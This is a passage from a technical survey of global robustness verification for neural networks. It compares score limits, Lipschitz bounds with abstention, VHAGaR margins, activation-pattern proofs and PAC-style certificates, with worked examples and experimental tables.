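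Amir and colleagues tested the method mainly on networks that control something and output a number instead of a class. In Cartpole, a network moves a cart to balance a pole. The researchers trained 16 networks on a short platform, where all of them did well, and then measured their disagreement over positions on a much longer one. In Mountain Car, a network drives a car out of a valley, and the harder version starts the car further away and moves the goal. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The researchers trained its networks on sending rates of up to 1.5 times a connection's capacity and then tested them on rates of up to 8 times its capacity. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) added networks that learn to sum two of ten numbers, trained on values between −10 and 10 and tested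 on values between −1,000 and 1,000.

In each test, every network the method kept did well in simulations or on inputs sampled from the new setting. The last column gives the chance that a random selection of the same size would have done as well.

| Task | Networks | Did well in the new setting | Kept | Chance of keeping only good networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
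| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 5 | 18.1% |
| Aurora | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

Random selection would succeed in all four about once in 59,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The arithmetic test was easier than it looks because the researchers built the pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method also discards many good networks, including 7 of the 12 in Mountain Car.

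The role of formal proof is less clear. The Cartpole experiment alone took 48,000 queries. When Amir and colleagues replaced Marabou with gradient attacks, which follow a network's slopes towards larger disagreements, the method kept at least one bad network in 8 of 15 runs. Comparing the networks on 1,000 random inputs let bad networks through in Mountain Car and in one of two Aurora experiments, but not in Cartpole, arithmetic or the other Aurora experiment. Verification was the most reliable of these options, but a team with many networks to screen could start with random inputs.

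VeryDiff's method would probably not speed up these queries much, because two independently trained networks can compute similar functions with very different weights. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, is enough to make a neuron-by-neuron comparison meaningless, even though the network's output stays the same.

### Shared errors

Agreement cannot prove that an answer is right, as Amir and colleagues acknowledge and their arithmetic networks illustrate. On 5,000 sampled inputs from the wider range, the three networks in one selected group made errors of up to 57, 70 and 85 in sums that can range from −2,000 to 2,000. Averaging their answers partly cancelled these errors, but the largest remaining error was still 36.

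*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the limits on how often two classifiers can disagree. If each misclassifies a share e of inputs, they can disagree on any share from 0 to 2e. They disagree on none if they always make the same mistakes, and on 2e if they never err on the same input. Two classifiers with 75% accuracy could therefore agree on every input and both be wrong on a quarter of them.

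In practice, the rate often falls in the middle of this range. The same work reports that two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Suppose this holds for a two-class task on which each network is wrong on 10% of inputs. The networks disagree on 10% of inputs, and exactly one of them is wrong on each of those. Each network is therefore wrong alone on 5% of inputs, and both are wrong together on another 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%. Agreement is still useful, since an answer on which both networks agree is wrong 5.6% of the time instead of 10%, but it misses half of each network's errors.

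The Karenina hypothesis works best when mistakes come from chance rather than from the training data. A controller on an unfamiliar stretch of platform has no training examples to follow, so its behaviour there depends partly on its random initial weights, and other networks will probably behave differently. But if past loan officers turned down reliable applicants from one district, every network trained on their decisions may learn to reject those applicants with high confidence. A verifier could then prove confidence-based equivalence between any two of these networks, even though both wrongly reject the same people.

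## The case for bounding scores and margins instead of softmax confidence

Checking a confidence threshold with a verifier requires first converting it into a margin between logits, and this conversion is inexact with more than two classes. Several groups avoid it by stating their guarantees in terms of scores or margins.

### Scores that cannot jump

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, limited how far the scores may move instead of forbidding a change of class. For a tolerance ε and a limit d, they required

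for all x and y in the domain: if |x − y| ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| < d for every class i

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. They call this raw score "confidence", but softmax plays no part in it.

With local robustness, a user has to pick a sensible tolerance for each input, because an input deep inside a class should withstand large changes while one near a boundary can't. The definition avoids this by limiting score changes, and the same limit can apply everywhere. Two inputs on either side of a boundary may get different classes, as long as their scores are similar.

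Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that users cannot tell from such a limit whether the class changes. That is true of the limit alone, but combining it with the margin can show that the class stays the same, just as ε-equivalence implies confidence-based equivalence at a high enough threshold. With d = 1, the asymmetric rule holds for predictions above 88.1% confidence and the symmetric rule above 73.1%. A proof about scores therefore also proves both confidence-based rules at some threshold.

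The tools of 2017 could rarely produce such a proof. Reluplex, the forerunner of Marabou, handled local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons but global robustness for only a few dozen. In a small neighbourhood, most ReLUs are always on or always off, so the solver can treat them as linear. Over a whole domain, many more can be either on or off, and the second copy of the network doubles their number. Katz and colleagues suggested checking score changes around fixed inputs for the time being. One such query on an ACAS Xu network still took 10.6 hours, or 2.5 hours on five machines.

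They also proposed dividing the domain into parts and checking each part separately. This is unsafe for rules about classes because it misses pairs of inputs that lie on opposite sides of a cut. For scores, a missed pair can differ by at most 2d, because the straight line between the two inputs crosses the cut and the score can change by at most d on each side of the crossing.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

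SABRE, the 2026 tool by Fukuda and colleagues, checks the score-change property for one output at a time. It builds on RaVeN, an approximate verifier from 2024 that tracks both runs and the difference between them at each neuron.

The second neuron of the toy network shows where RaVeN loses precision. If both inputs may change by up to 0.1, the sums entering this neuron in the two runs differ by some s between −0.2 and 0.2. After ReLU, the output difference lies between 0 and s. Plotted against s, the possible differences form two triangles that touch at s = 0. Linear constraints cannot describe that shape, so RaVeN encloses it in a parallelogram. At s = 0, where the true output difference is zero, the parallelogram allows anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

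Ordinary branch and bound reduces this error by considering separately the cases where a neuron is on and off in one of the runs. SABRE instead considers s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0 separately. Each case contains just one of the triangles, which linear constraints describe exactly. The whole procedure is a loop over a queue of problems:

1. Bound the change in the output. If it stays within d, this problem is finished.
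2. If not, run the real network on the pair of inputs that the bound suggests, and report a violation if the scores really differ by more than d.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron, split on the sign of its difference and add both halves to the queue.

The property holds once the queue is empty. SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. It computes these estimates from the dual of the linear program, a companion problem whose terms can be traced to single neurons. The algorithm checks both halves of the first split, although checking one would be enough because swapping x and y turns one half into the other.

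Ordinary splitting eventually makes every neuron linear and the analysis exact. SABRE never reaches that point, because knowing the sign of a difference does not determine whether the neuron is on or off. The method is therefore incomplete, a deliberate tradeoff for faster early progress.

They tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The last column gives the better of two versions of ordinary splitting.

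| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by ordinary splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

Together, RaVeN and SABRE solved 319 problems (39%). The choice of neuron matters a great deal, since the same method added 9 traffic-sign problems with random choices instead of 33.

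CIFAR-10 is the exception to SABRE's lead, and the size of ε seems to be the reason. When ε let the two images differ by one brightness step per pixel, ordinary splitting solved an additional 16 problems and SABRE an additional 5. At three steps, ordinary splitting added 4 and SABRE 8. Small input differences stay small inside the network, so splitting on their sign removes little error. This network also has unusually many undecided neurons.

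Only the ACAS Xu problems cover the ranges in which the network is meant to operate. Each image problem covers a small box around one picture, extending at most 12 brightness steps in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. Both inputs can vary within the box, which is more than local robustness allows, but the boxes still cover little of the input space.

### Limiting the slope and abstaining

A limit on score changes applies to one chosen ε. A Lipschitz constant covers every distance at once. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if

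|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y

so L is the steepest slope the function can have. For classification, the useful functions are the differences between logits. In the one-dimensional classifier with logits x and 0, the difference has L = 1. In the toy network, no difference between two logits changes by more than 4 when each input changes by up to 1, so L = 4.

The networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* use this constant to decide when to abstain. They have an extra output whose score is

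the largest value of zⱼ + εL over all the rivals j of the predicted class

The abstain score is the highest score a rival class could reach, relative to the predicted class, within ε. If the predicted class's logit does not exceed it, the network abstains. For the toy input (2, 1), with logits 2, 1 and 0, the abstain score at ε = 0.1 is 1.4, so the network predicts A. At ε = 0.3 it is 2.2, so the network abstains. Abstaining is justified here because the input (2.3, 0.7) has logits 1.4, 1.6 and 0, which changes the class to B.

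For any input, if the network answers rather than abstains, its answer is stable within ε, and proving this requires no search. The difficulty is finding a small enough L. The researchers bound it by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. This bound is quick to compute, but for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network it is around ten million, which would make the network abstain on almost every input.

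Training therefore includes the abstain output. "Abstain" is never the correct label, so training penalises any steepness that triggers it. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the bound to 15.8, and a search for steep places showed that the true constant is at least 11.0. The trained network classified 77.0% of test images correctly if abstentions are ignored. Its answer was both correct and guaranteed at ε = 36/255 for 58.4% of the images. An ordinary network was correct on 85.7% and guaranteed on none. Since L is calculated only once, certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds.

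Unlike most of the verifiers, these experiments use the straight-line distance between two images, which combines the changes to all pixels. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, a distance of 36/255 allows each to change by only about two-thirds of a brightness step. The method works with other distances, but the researchers found their bound on L too loose for the distance that measures only the largest change.

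*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that whenever local slopes certify a classifier's answers on a finite set of inputs, another classifier gives the same answers on those inputs, and a single global slope certifies them all. This addresses an objection in some earlier work that a global slope is too crude for certification, because most networks are much flatter around typical inputs than at their steepest point. The proof constructs a score that rises steadily with distance from the decision boundary, as in the one-dimensional classifier. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier, and on CIFAR-10 the flatter network was 8.7 percentage points less accurate.

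### From a slope to a confidence threshold

A Lipschitz constant also gives the confidence-based rules directly. Suppose the network puts x in class i with confidence above κ. By the margin formula, class i leads every rival by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Moving from x to a neighbour y changes each of these leads by at most εL. They all stay positive, and the class stays the same, if

εL ≤ ln(κ/(1 − κ))

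This is enough for asymmetric robustness. Breaking the symmetric rule takes twice as large a change, because the new class must gain the same lead in turn. That is impossible if

εL ≤ 2 · ln(κ/(1 − κ))

When L = 10 and κ = 0.9, ln(κ/(1 − κ)) is 2.197, so the asymmetric rule holds for every ε up to 0.220 and the symmetric rule for every ε up to 0.439. With the same L and ε = 0.1, εL is 1, so the asymmetric rule holds for thresholds κ of at least 73.1% and the symmetric rule for thresholds of at least 62.2%.

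For the CIFAR-10 network with the bound of 15.8, we cautiously assume that the bound limits single logits, so a lead can change twice as fast as a logit. At ε = 36/255, εL is then 4.46. The asymmetric rule therefore holds above 98.9% confidence and the symmetric rule above 90.3%, for every possible image and without a verifier. The same reasoning could settle one of TwoSafe's open cases, the particle classifier at ε = 0.001 and κ = 0.8, where a proof that L is at most 1,386 would establish the asymmetric rule.

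The converse does not hold. If the one-dimensional classifier's first logit is still x up to x = 2 but climbs 100 times as fast after that, the decision boundary and the confidences around it stay the same, so the asymmetric rule still holds at ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.6. But L is now 100, εL is 10, and the argument from slopes would require a confidence above 99.995%. Unlike the confidence-based rules, a Lipschitz bound also restricts steepness where the network is already confident, even though steepness there does not change the predicted class.

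### Searching for the smallest safe margin

VHAGaR, the tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, calculates the smallest margin above which a given change to the input cannot alter the class. The change can be the usual one, in which every pixel may vary within a tolerance, or a specific edit such as brightening the image, rotating it by 10 degrees or blackening a square.

Solvers cannot directly minimise a margin subject to a condition on all inputs, so VHAGaR instead considers the inputs that an allowed change can push into another class and looks for the one with the largest margin. No allowed change can alter the class of an input with a larger margin than that. For the one-dimensional classifier with ε = 0.1, the input it looks for is x = −0.1, which has a margin of 0.1 and changes class when moved to 0.

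The search is a mixed-integer program, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints while some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets one such switch, a. If the sum s entering a neuron lies between −1 and 1, four constraints describe the neuron's value z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ a, z ≤ s + 1 − a

Setting a = 1 forces z = s, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. The program contains two copies of the network, so it has two of these binary variables for every ReLU, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with their number.

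Two techniques make this manageable. The first uses how the perturbation affects individual neurons. If it blackens one pixel, any first-layer neuron not connected to that pixel has the same value in both copies, and the value of any neuron that gives the pixel a positive weight cannot increase. Such facts remove switches or link them together. The second technique is an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs and adjusts them all to find failures with ever larger margins. The solver can then ignore any margin below the largest one found. Together, the two techniques made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster than the plain program.

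VHAGaR's solver maintains a lower bound, set by the worst failure it has found so far, and an upper bound, above which it has ruled out failures. Both bounds remain valid if time runs out, so the user still gets an interval, whereas a user who stops TwoSafe early at a chosen κ may learn nothing.

The results below come from runs limited to three hours and cover every possible setting of the pixels. All margins are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce, averaged over classes. The last column gives the largest margin that any image in the dataset reaches.

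| Network | Change to the image | Smallest safe margin | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 5 × 5 black square in a corner | 9% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 30% |
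| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 9 × 9 black square in a corner | 24–25% | 43% |

Marabou, adapted to the same task, never produced an upper bound below 100%, so it guaranteed nothing about any input the network could receive.

The last two columns help identify vacuous guarantees. For the 550-neuron network, the corner-square guarantee covers many real digits, but the rotation guarantee covers hardly any because even the most confident images fall far short of the required margin. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive. The bounds are probably high because the domain includes images nobody would ever submit. For example, shifting a fine checkerboard by one pixel inverts every pixel, while the same shift barely changes a handwritten digit. When the researchers rotated images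 from the dataset instead, the most confident failure had a margin of only 11%.

The table also understates the margin needed for full protection, because each figure is an average over pairs of classes. With a small black square in the middle of the image, a margin of 2 is enough to keep a 5 from being classified as a 4, but keeping it from being classified as a 0 takes a margin of 13. A user who wants to rule out every change of class needs the highest margin among the pairs.

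In practice, margins can distinguish inputs that softmax confidence cannot in networks like these. The largest margin of the 2,077-neuron network is about 147, and 25% of that is about 37. At that margin, confidence is within one part in a hundred trillion of 100%, and the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use rounds it to exactly 1. Many unsafe inputs also have confidences that round to 1, so no confidence threshold could separate them from the safe ones.

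### A common format for global rules

Score limits, Lipschitz bounds and abstention rules all compare several runs of one network. Boetius and Leue express such rules in a single format, which they call neural-network-defined hyperproperties. The format places one hand-built network before the copies of the classifier and another after them. The first turns a box of numbers into the inputs to be compared, and the verifier has to prove that the second never returns a negative number. This extends their arrangement for pairs of nearby inputs to other rules and any number of copies.

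Monotonicity is a simple example. A lender may require that an applicant's risk score never rises when income rises and everything else stays the same. The box contains the applicant's data x and a second income t. The rest is

a = x with the income replaced by min(income, t)

b = x with the income replaced by max(income, t)

result = risk(a) − risk(b)

ReLUs can compute the minimum and maximum exactly, since max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. A monotonicity specification doesn't have to exempt inputs near decision boundaries, because a useful network can satisfy it everywhere.

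This version corrects a slip in the paper by using the same x for both applicants. The published formula lets all their other data differ as well, so two people with equal incomes would need equal risk scores whatever their debts. The score could then depend only on income.

Dependency fairness takes more copies of the network because it requires people who differ only in a sensitive attribute to get the same class. An attribute with six possible values needs six copies. Boetius and Leue consider this notion overly simplistic. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically, but withholding an attribute is known to be insufficient for fairness in practice.

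The confidence-based rules fit the format too. Write leadᵢ for the margin of class i over its highest rival, and m for ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For asymmetric robustness, the second hand-built network can return

the smallest value of max(m − leadᵢ(x), leadᵢ(y)) over all classes i

which is negative only if some class leads by more than m at x and has lost its lead at y. For the one-dimensional classifier with κ = 0.52, the pair 0.09 and −0.01 gives about −0.01, a violation. As with any use of the margin formula, with three or more classes the check also covers some inputs whose confidence is below κ.

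Boetius and Leue ran no experiments. A rule that can be written down may still not be provable, as the Marabou-based tool's failures on larger networks showed. The format is most useful for rules that no specialised tool can check, and for testing whether a specialised tool is better than a general one.

### What each guarantee tells a user

The guarantees differ in what a user has to look up when a new input arrives.

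| Guarantee | What the user checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Score change of at most d | nothing | no score moves by more than d within ε |
| Lipschitz bound with abstention | whether the network abstained | the class is stable within ε |
| VHAGaR's smallest safe margin | the margin | the class survives the chosen kind of change |
| Asymmetric confidence-based robustness | the confidence | the class is stable within ε |
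| Monotonicity | nothing | raising the input never raises the score |

A limit on score changes suits systems that use the score directly, such as a controller that turns a network's output into a steering angle. For a classifier, the user still has to compare the limit with the margin.

A rule based on margin guarantees more predictions than one based on confidence. In the earlier ten-class example, the input has a margin of 2.3 but a confidence of only 52.6%. A rule for predictions above 90% does not cover it, but if εL = 2.197, its margin is enough to guarantee its class. Users can calculate the margin without access to the logits, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest softmax probabilities. For the toy network, ln(66.5/24.5) recovers the margin of 1. The calculation fails if the software has rounded the top probability to 1 and the rest to 0.

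Margin guarantees are also more robust to changes of scale. Doubling every logit also doubles L, VHAGaR's bound and the margin of every input, so the same inputs remain protected. But inputs can then meet a 90% confidence threshold with half the original margin previously required, so a rule proved before the change may no longer hold.

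## The case for guarantees over selected regions or most inputs

Proofs over a whole domain succeed only on small networks, unless designers train the network specially, for example to limit its slope. TwoSafe's largest network has 500 ReLUs, and VHAGaR's has about 2,000 neurons. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), co-written by one of VHAGaR's two designers, states that global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. In practice, people run a local verifier around every image in a test set and use the share that passes to estimate global robustness. This helps them compare networks but guarantees nothing about other images.

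A second complaint is that a whole domain includes images no user would ever submit, and a global proof can fail because of just one of them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) therefore replaces the domain with a probabilistic program, which generates inputs by making random choices, and estimates the network's robustness on those inputs.

Researchers who accept these complaints have weakened the global guarantee in different ways. Some go back to guarantees about single images but take confidence into account, some use the network's neurons to define larger regions, and some guarantee the property only for most inputs.

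### Confidence around a single image

Afzal and colleagues fix one input x₀, as in local robustness, and change what has to hold around it. Their grammar uses "and" and "or" to combine linear inequalities between logits with comparisons between a class's confidence and a constant. Three of the properties it can express are as follows, each for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε:

- relaxed robustness: x gets the class of x₀, or conf(f(x)) < κ
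- strong robustness: if conf(f(x₀)) ≥ κ₁, then x gets the same class with confidence above κ₂, where κ₂ is lower than κ₁
- smoothness: the confidence in the class of x₀ changes by less than a fixed amount between x₀ and x

Relaxed robustness allows wrong answers that the network gives with low confidence. In one example, a network labels a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence, but changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps can turn the answer into "deer" with 24.13% confidence. The photograph therefore fails ordinary local robustness. However, a verifier proved that no change within this limit produces a wrong answer with 80% confidence or more, so the photograph passes relaxed robustness at κ = 0.8. By contrast, the earlier picture of a ship fails strong robustness because the network's confidence collapses, even though the label stays the same.

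Requiring relaxed robustness at every x₀ in the domain would give the asymmetric global rule, under which no confident input can have a neighbour of another class. Requiring it only at every confident x₀ would give the symmetric global rule. Afzal and colleagues prove relaxed robustness at one x₀ at a time, so all their results are local.

The grammar also covers properties that do not involve confidence. For example, top-k robustness requires the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same, in any order. With k = 2, the prediction for a handwritten digit can change from 7 to 9 if those are the top two classes both before and after the input changes.

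### From a property to extra layers

The extra ReLUs that Afzal and colleagues add to a network can also test nested properties. Rewriting such a property as a plain list of conditions can make it exponentially longer. Their method adds neurons only in proportion to the property's length, and at most one layer per level of nesting.

Relaxed robustness on the toy network is an example. Let x₀ = (2, 1), which gets class A, and let κ = 0.9. By the margin formula, a violation of relaxed robustness requires B to lead both other classes by at least 2.197, or C to do so. For B, the first new layer computes

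s_B = max(0, 2.197 − z_B + z_A + η/2) + max(0, 2.197 − z_B + z_C + η/2)

where η is the encoding's tolerance of 0.0001. If B has both leads, neither term exceeds η/2, so s_B is at most η. The layer computes s_C for class C in the same way, and a final layer combines the two:

y = max(0, 2η − s_B) + max(0, 2η − s_C)

If either class has the leads it needs, its term and y are both at least η. A proof that y stays below η for every x within ε of x₀ therefore rules out all violations. At x₀ the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which gives s_B = 4.39, s_C = 7.39 and y = 0. Logits of 0, 3 and 0 would give s_B = 0 and y = 2η, which is a violation.

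With a single number to push up or down, gradient attacks also become easier to apply.

### What the 8,870 benchmarks cover

Afzal and colleagues report experiments on 8,870 benchmarks, using 15 networks and four image collections. Their appendix lists 458 combinations of network, image and tolerance, so the larger figure apparently counts each combination again for different properties and thresholds. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN timed out less often with the extra layers than Marabou did. Marabou did better with the layers than when given the same properties directly.

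α,β-CROWN proved ordinary local robustness, without a confidence condition, for about 72% of the queries about digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As expected, adding the condition and raising κ increased the number of proofs and reduced the number of counterexamples.

For the digits, though, some of the extra proofs may be vacuous. None of the original digit images reached a confidence of 57%, and in two published examples the confidence was about 23%. With ten classes, a confidence of 23% means the top logit exceeds the runner-up by at most about 1. If the confidence stays this low for all small changes to an image, relaxed robustness at κ = 0.8 holds for that image whatever the network predicts.

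The largest network, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters but accounts for only 18 of the 458 combinations. Without a confidence condition, α,β-CROWN proved 6 of these, refuted 1 and timed out on 11. At κ = 0.9 it also proved the refuted one, for a total of seven, but the 11 timeouts remained at every threshold. These queries were easier than usual because each involved ruling out only one particular wrong class. Each proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image. In the example that Afzal and colleagues illustrate, ε is 0.00001, far less than one brightness step.

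The traffic-sign networks did worst. At every threshold up to 98%, 42 of the 45 queries had counterexamples and 3 timed out. Excusing low-confidence mistakes did not help these networks because they made mistakes with high confidence. One was 100% confident that a sign showed a speed limit of 80 km/h, but after a change of at most five brightness steps per pixel, it was 99.99% confident that the limit was 120 km/h.

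### Regions defined by neurons

A local proof rarely covers a new image because real images are far apart. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that even the two closest test images in the MNIST digit collection differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2021 verification competition tested digits at tolerances of 0.05 or less. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* therefore groups images by which neurons they activate, since images of the same class often activate the same neurons even when their pixels differ.

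A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if it is zero. To find the activation pattern of a class, the researchers run all its training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. At an agreement level of 99%, a neuron enters the pattern as "on" if at least 99% of the images switch it on, and as "off" if at most 1% do. All other neurons are left out. In a small example with six neurons, five had the same state for all ten training points of one class, so an input had to match only those five.

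Lowering the agreement level makes a pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify and an input has to match all of them. For the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images, the trade-off looks like this:

| Agreement level | Images of a 1 that match | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

Marabou then tries to prove that every input in the whole domain that matches the pattern gets the right class. The pattern makes this easier by fixing many neurons as on or off. At the 99% level, Marabou proved the property for the digit 1 on a network with over 1,000 neurons. The proof covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. The abstract gives this as 84% of the MNIST data, but the paper reports such a proof only for the digit 1. Together, the ten digits' patterns match 78% of the test images at this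 level. Marabou also proved that no input can match the patterns of two different digits, which was false at the 100% level.

This is a large gain in coverage, but the property is not robustness in the usual sense. For example, suppose a classifier has one input x and the logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Every positive input switches the first neuron on and the second off, and every negative input does the reverse. Each pattern provably implies one class, no input matches both patterns, and together they cover everything except zero. Yet 0.001 and −0.001 get different classes. The property holds up to the decision boundary because it involves no comparison between an input and its neighbours. If an image matches the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees that the network labels it 1, but the user can already see that from the output.

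A system could still use the patterns as a filter and accept an answer only if the input matches the pattern of the predicted class. An attacker would then have to match the wrong class's pattern as well as change the prediction. That is probably harder, but none of these proofs rules it out.

The researchers also combined patterns with distance. They took seven digit images that had misclassified neighbours and used Marabou to check only the neighbours that matched the pattern of the image's class. With patterns at the 99% level, all seven images passed at ε = 0.05, and six passed at ε = 0.3. The images that passed still have misclassified neighbours, but those neighbours do not match the pattern, and an attacker has no reason to use only inputs that do. On CIFAR-10, with patterns at the 90% level and only one wrong class to rule out, three of seven images passed at ε = 0.12.

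Patterns that list fewer neurons cover more inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove neurons from a pattern one at a time and keep each removal if Marabou can still prove the property. In their example, local neighbourhoods around three reference points cover 4.23% of a slice of the ACAS Xu input space where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole slice covers 26.36%, and removing unnecessary neurons raises this to 32.43%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate which neurons matter, because verifying the resulting patterns was impractical.

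### A guarantee for most inputs

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) keep the asymmetric rule but let a small share of confident inputs break it. For each input in a random sample, they measure the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input of another class. A sampled input violates the rule for a given ε and κ if its distance is below ε and its confidence is at least κ.

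The certificate depends on three numbers that the user chooses in advance. The sample must be large enough to catch any kind of violation that has a probability of at least a. At least a share p of all inputs must reach the confidence threshold. And δ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every ε and κ for which the sample contains no violation, as long as enough of the sample reaches κ:

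Pr(distance to another class < ε, given confidence ≥ κ) < a/p

For their largest samples, Blohm and colleagues set a = 0.0001, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. A certificate then means that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are unstable, and the procedure has at most a 1% chance of producing a misleading sample.

The requirement on p prevents vacuous guarantees. With these settings, the method certifies a threshold only if at least about 13,100 of the 989,534 sampled images exceed it. The proofs from Marabou and TwoSafe include no such check.

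### Why the sample needs 989,534 images

If the user fixed ε and κ before drawing the sample, a short calculation would give the required sample size. Suppose a random input is a violation with probability at least a. Then the probability that s independent inputs include no violation is at most (1 − a)^s, which is below e^(−as). For a = 0.0001, about 53,000 inputs bring this down to 0.005. That is half of δ, and the other half covers the estimate of how many inputs reach κ.

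But the user picks ε and κ after seeing the sample, so the guarantee has to hold for all choices at once. Suppose each input is plotted as a point, with distance on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. The violations for a given ε and κ are the points in the corner-shaped region to the left of ε and at or above κ. These regions are so simple that a larger sample can give a guarantee for all of them at once. Two points can be placed so that some region contains both, either one alone, or neither. No three points allow every combination, because any region that contains the point with the greatest distance and the point with the lowest confidence also contains the others. The regions therefore have a VC dimension of 2.

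A standard theorem then says that the sample is large enough if

s ≥ 2/(a · ln 2) · (ln(2/δ) + 2 · ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−as/8)))

The factor 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension. Because s appears on both sides, the researchers solve for it numerically and get 989,534, almost 19 times the number for a single fixed choice. The formula does not depend on image size, the number of classes or network size, because the method reduces every input to two numbers.

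One sample of inputs also gives a curve of tolerance against confidence. At each confidence level, the method can certify a tolerance equal to the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. A user who gets a new answer with 95% confidence can look up how large a change it should withstand.

### How the certificates held up

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks, half trained normally and half trained to resist attacks. They made certificates from one part of the data and checked them against 10,000 test images. They measured distances with either PGD, a gradient attack, or auto_LiRPA, a sound but incomplete verifier. Verification takes longer, so they used smaller samples of 31,635 images for it and accepted a weaker limit.

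| Network | Parameters | Distance measured with | Limit a/p | Runs consistent with the certificate | Average minutes per run (ordinary, robust training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 50 of 50 | 8, 8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 28 of 30 | 245, 246 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 1% | 44 of 50 | 0.2, 0.3 |
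| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 272,000 | PGD | 1% | 42 of 50 | 5, 133 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 1% | 47 of 50 | 39, 308 |

Of 230 runs, 211 were consistent. The 19 failures are 8% of the runs, well above the 1% that δ allows, although most were slight. In the worst case, 1.7% of the confidently classified test images were less stable than guaranteed, above the limit of 1%. Blohm and colleagues suspect that the sample did not match the test images in two groups of 25 runs each. Without those groups, they count 5 failures in 180 runs, or 2.8%.

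The mismatch is plausible because they did not have a million fresh images. They made their samples by adding random noise to a smaller set of validation images. For such cases, they prove a second bound. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampling distribution and the real one give to any set of inputs. The limit then rises from a/p to

(a + Λ)/(p − Λ)

With a = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a mismatch of Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At Λ = 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Noisy copies of old images could easily differ from new photographs by more than half a percentage point by this measure, so the main evidence for these certificates is how well they did on the test images.

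How distance is measured also matters. auto_LiRPA gives a distance within which the class is guaranteed not to change, while PGD gives the distance to the nearest counterexample it finds, and a closer one may exist. The certificates for VGG11, the largest network, rely on PGD, so they bound only how often PGD will succeed on new inputs. A stronger attack might succeed more often.

Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, propose a different use of sampling. They train a small student network to imitate a large teacher, including its gradients, so that the student takes on the teacher's robustness properties. The student is small enough for a verifier to produce a global proof. Extending that proof to the teacher requires a statistical bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), so the teacher's guarantee is again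 only probabilistic.

### An attacker does not draw at random

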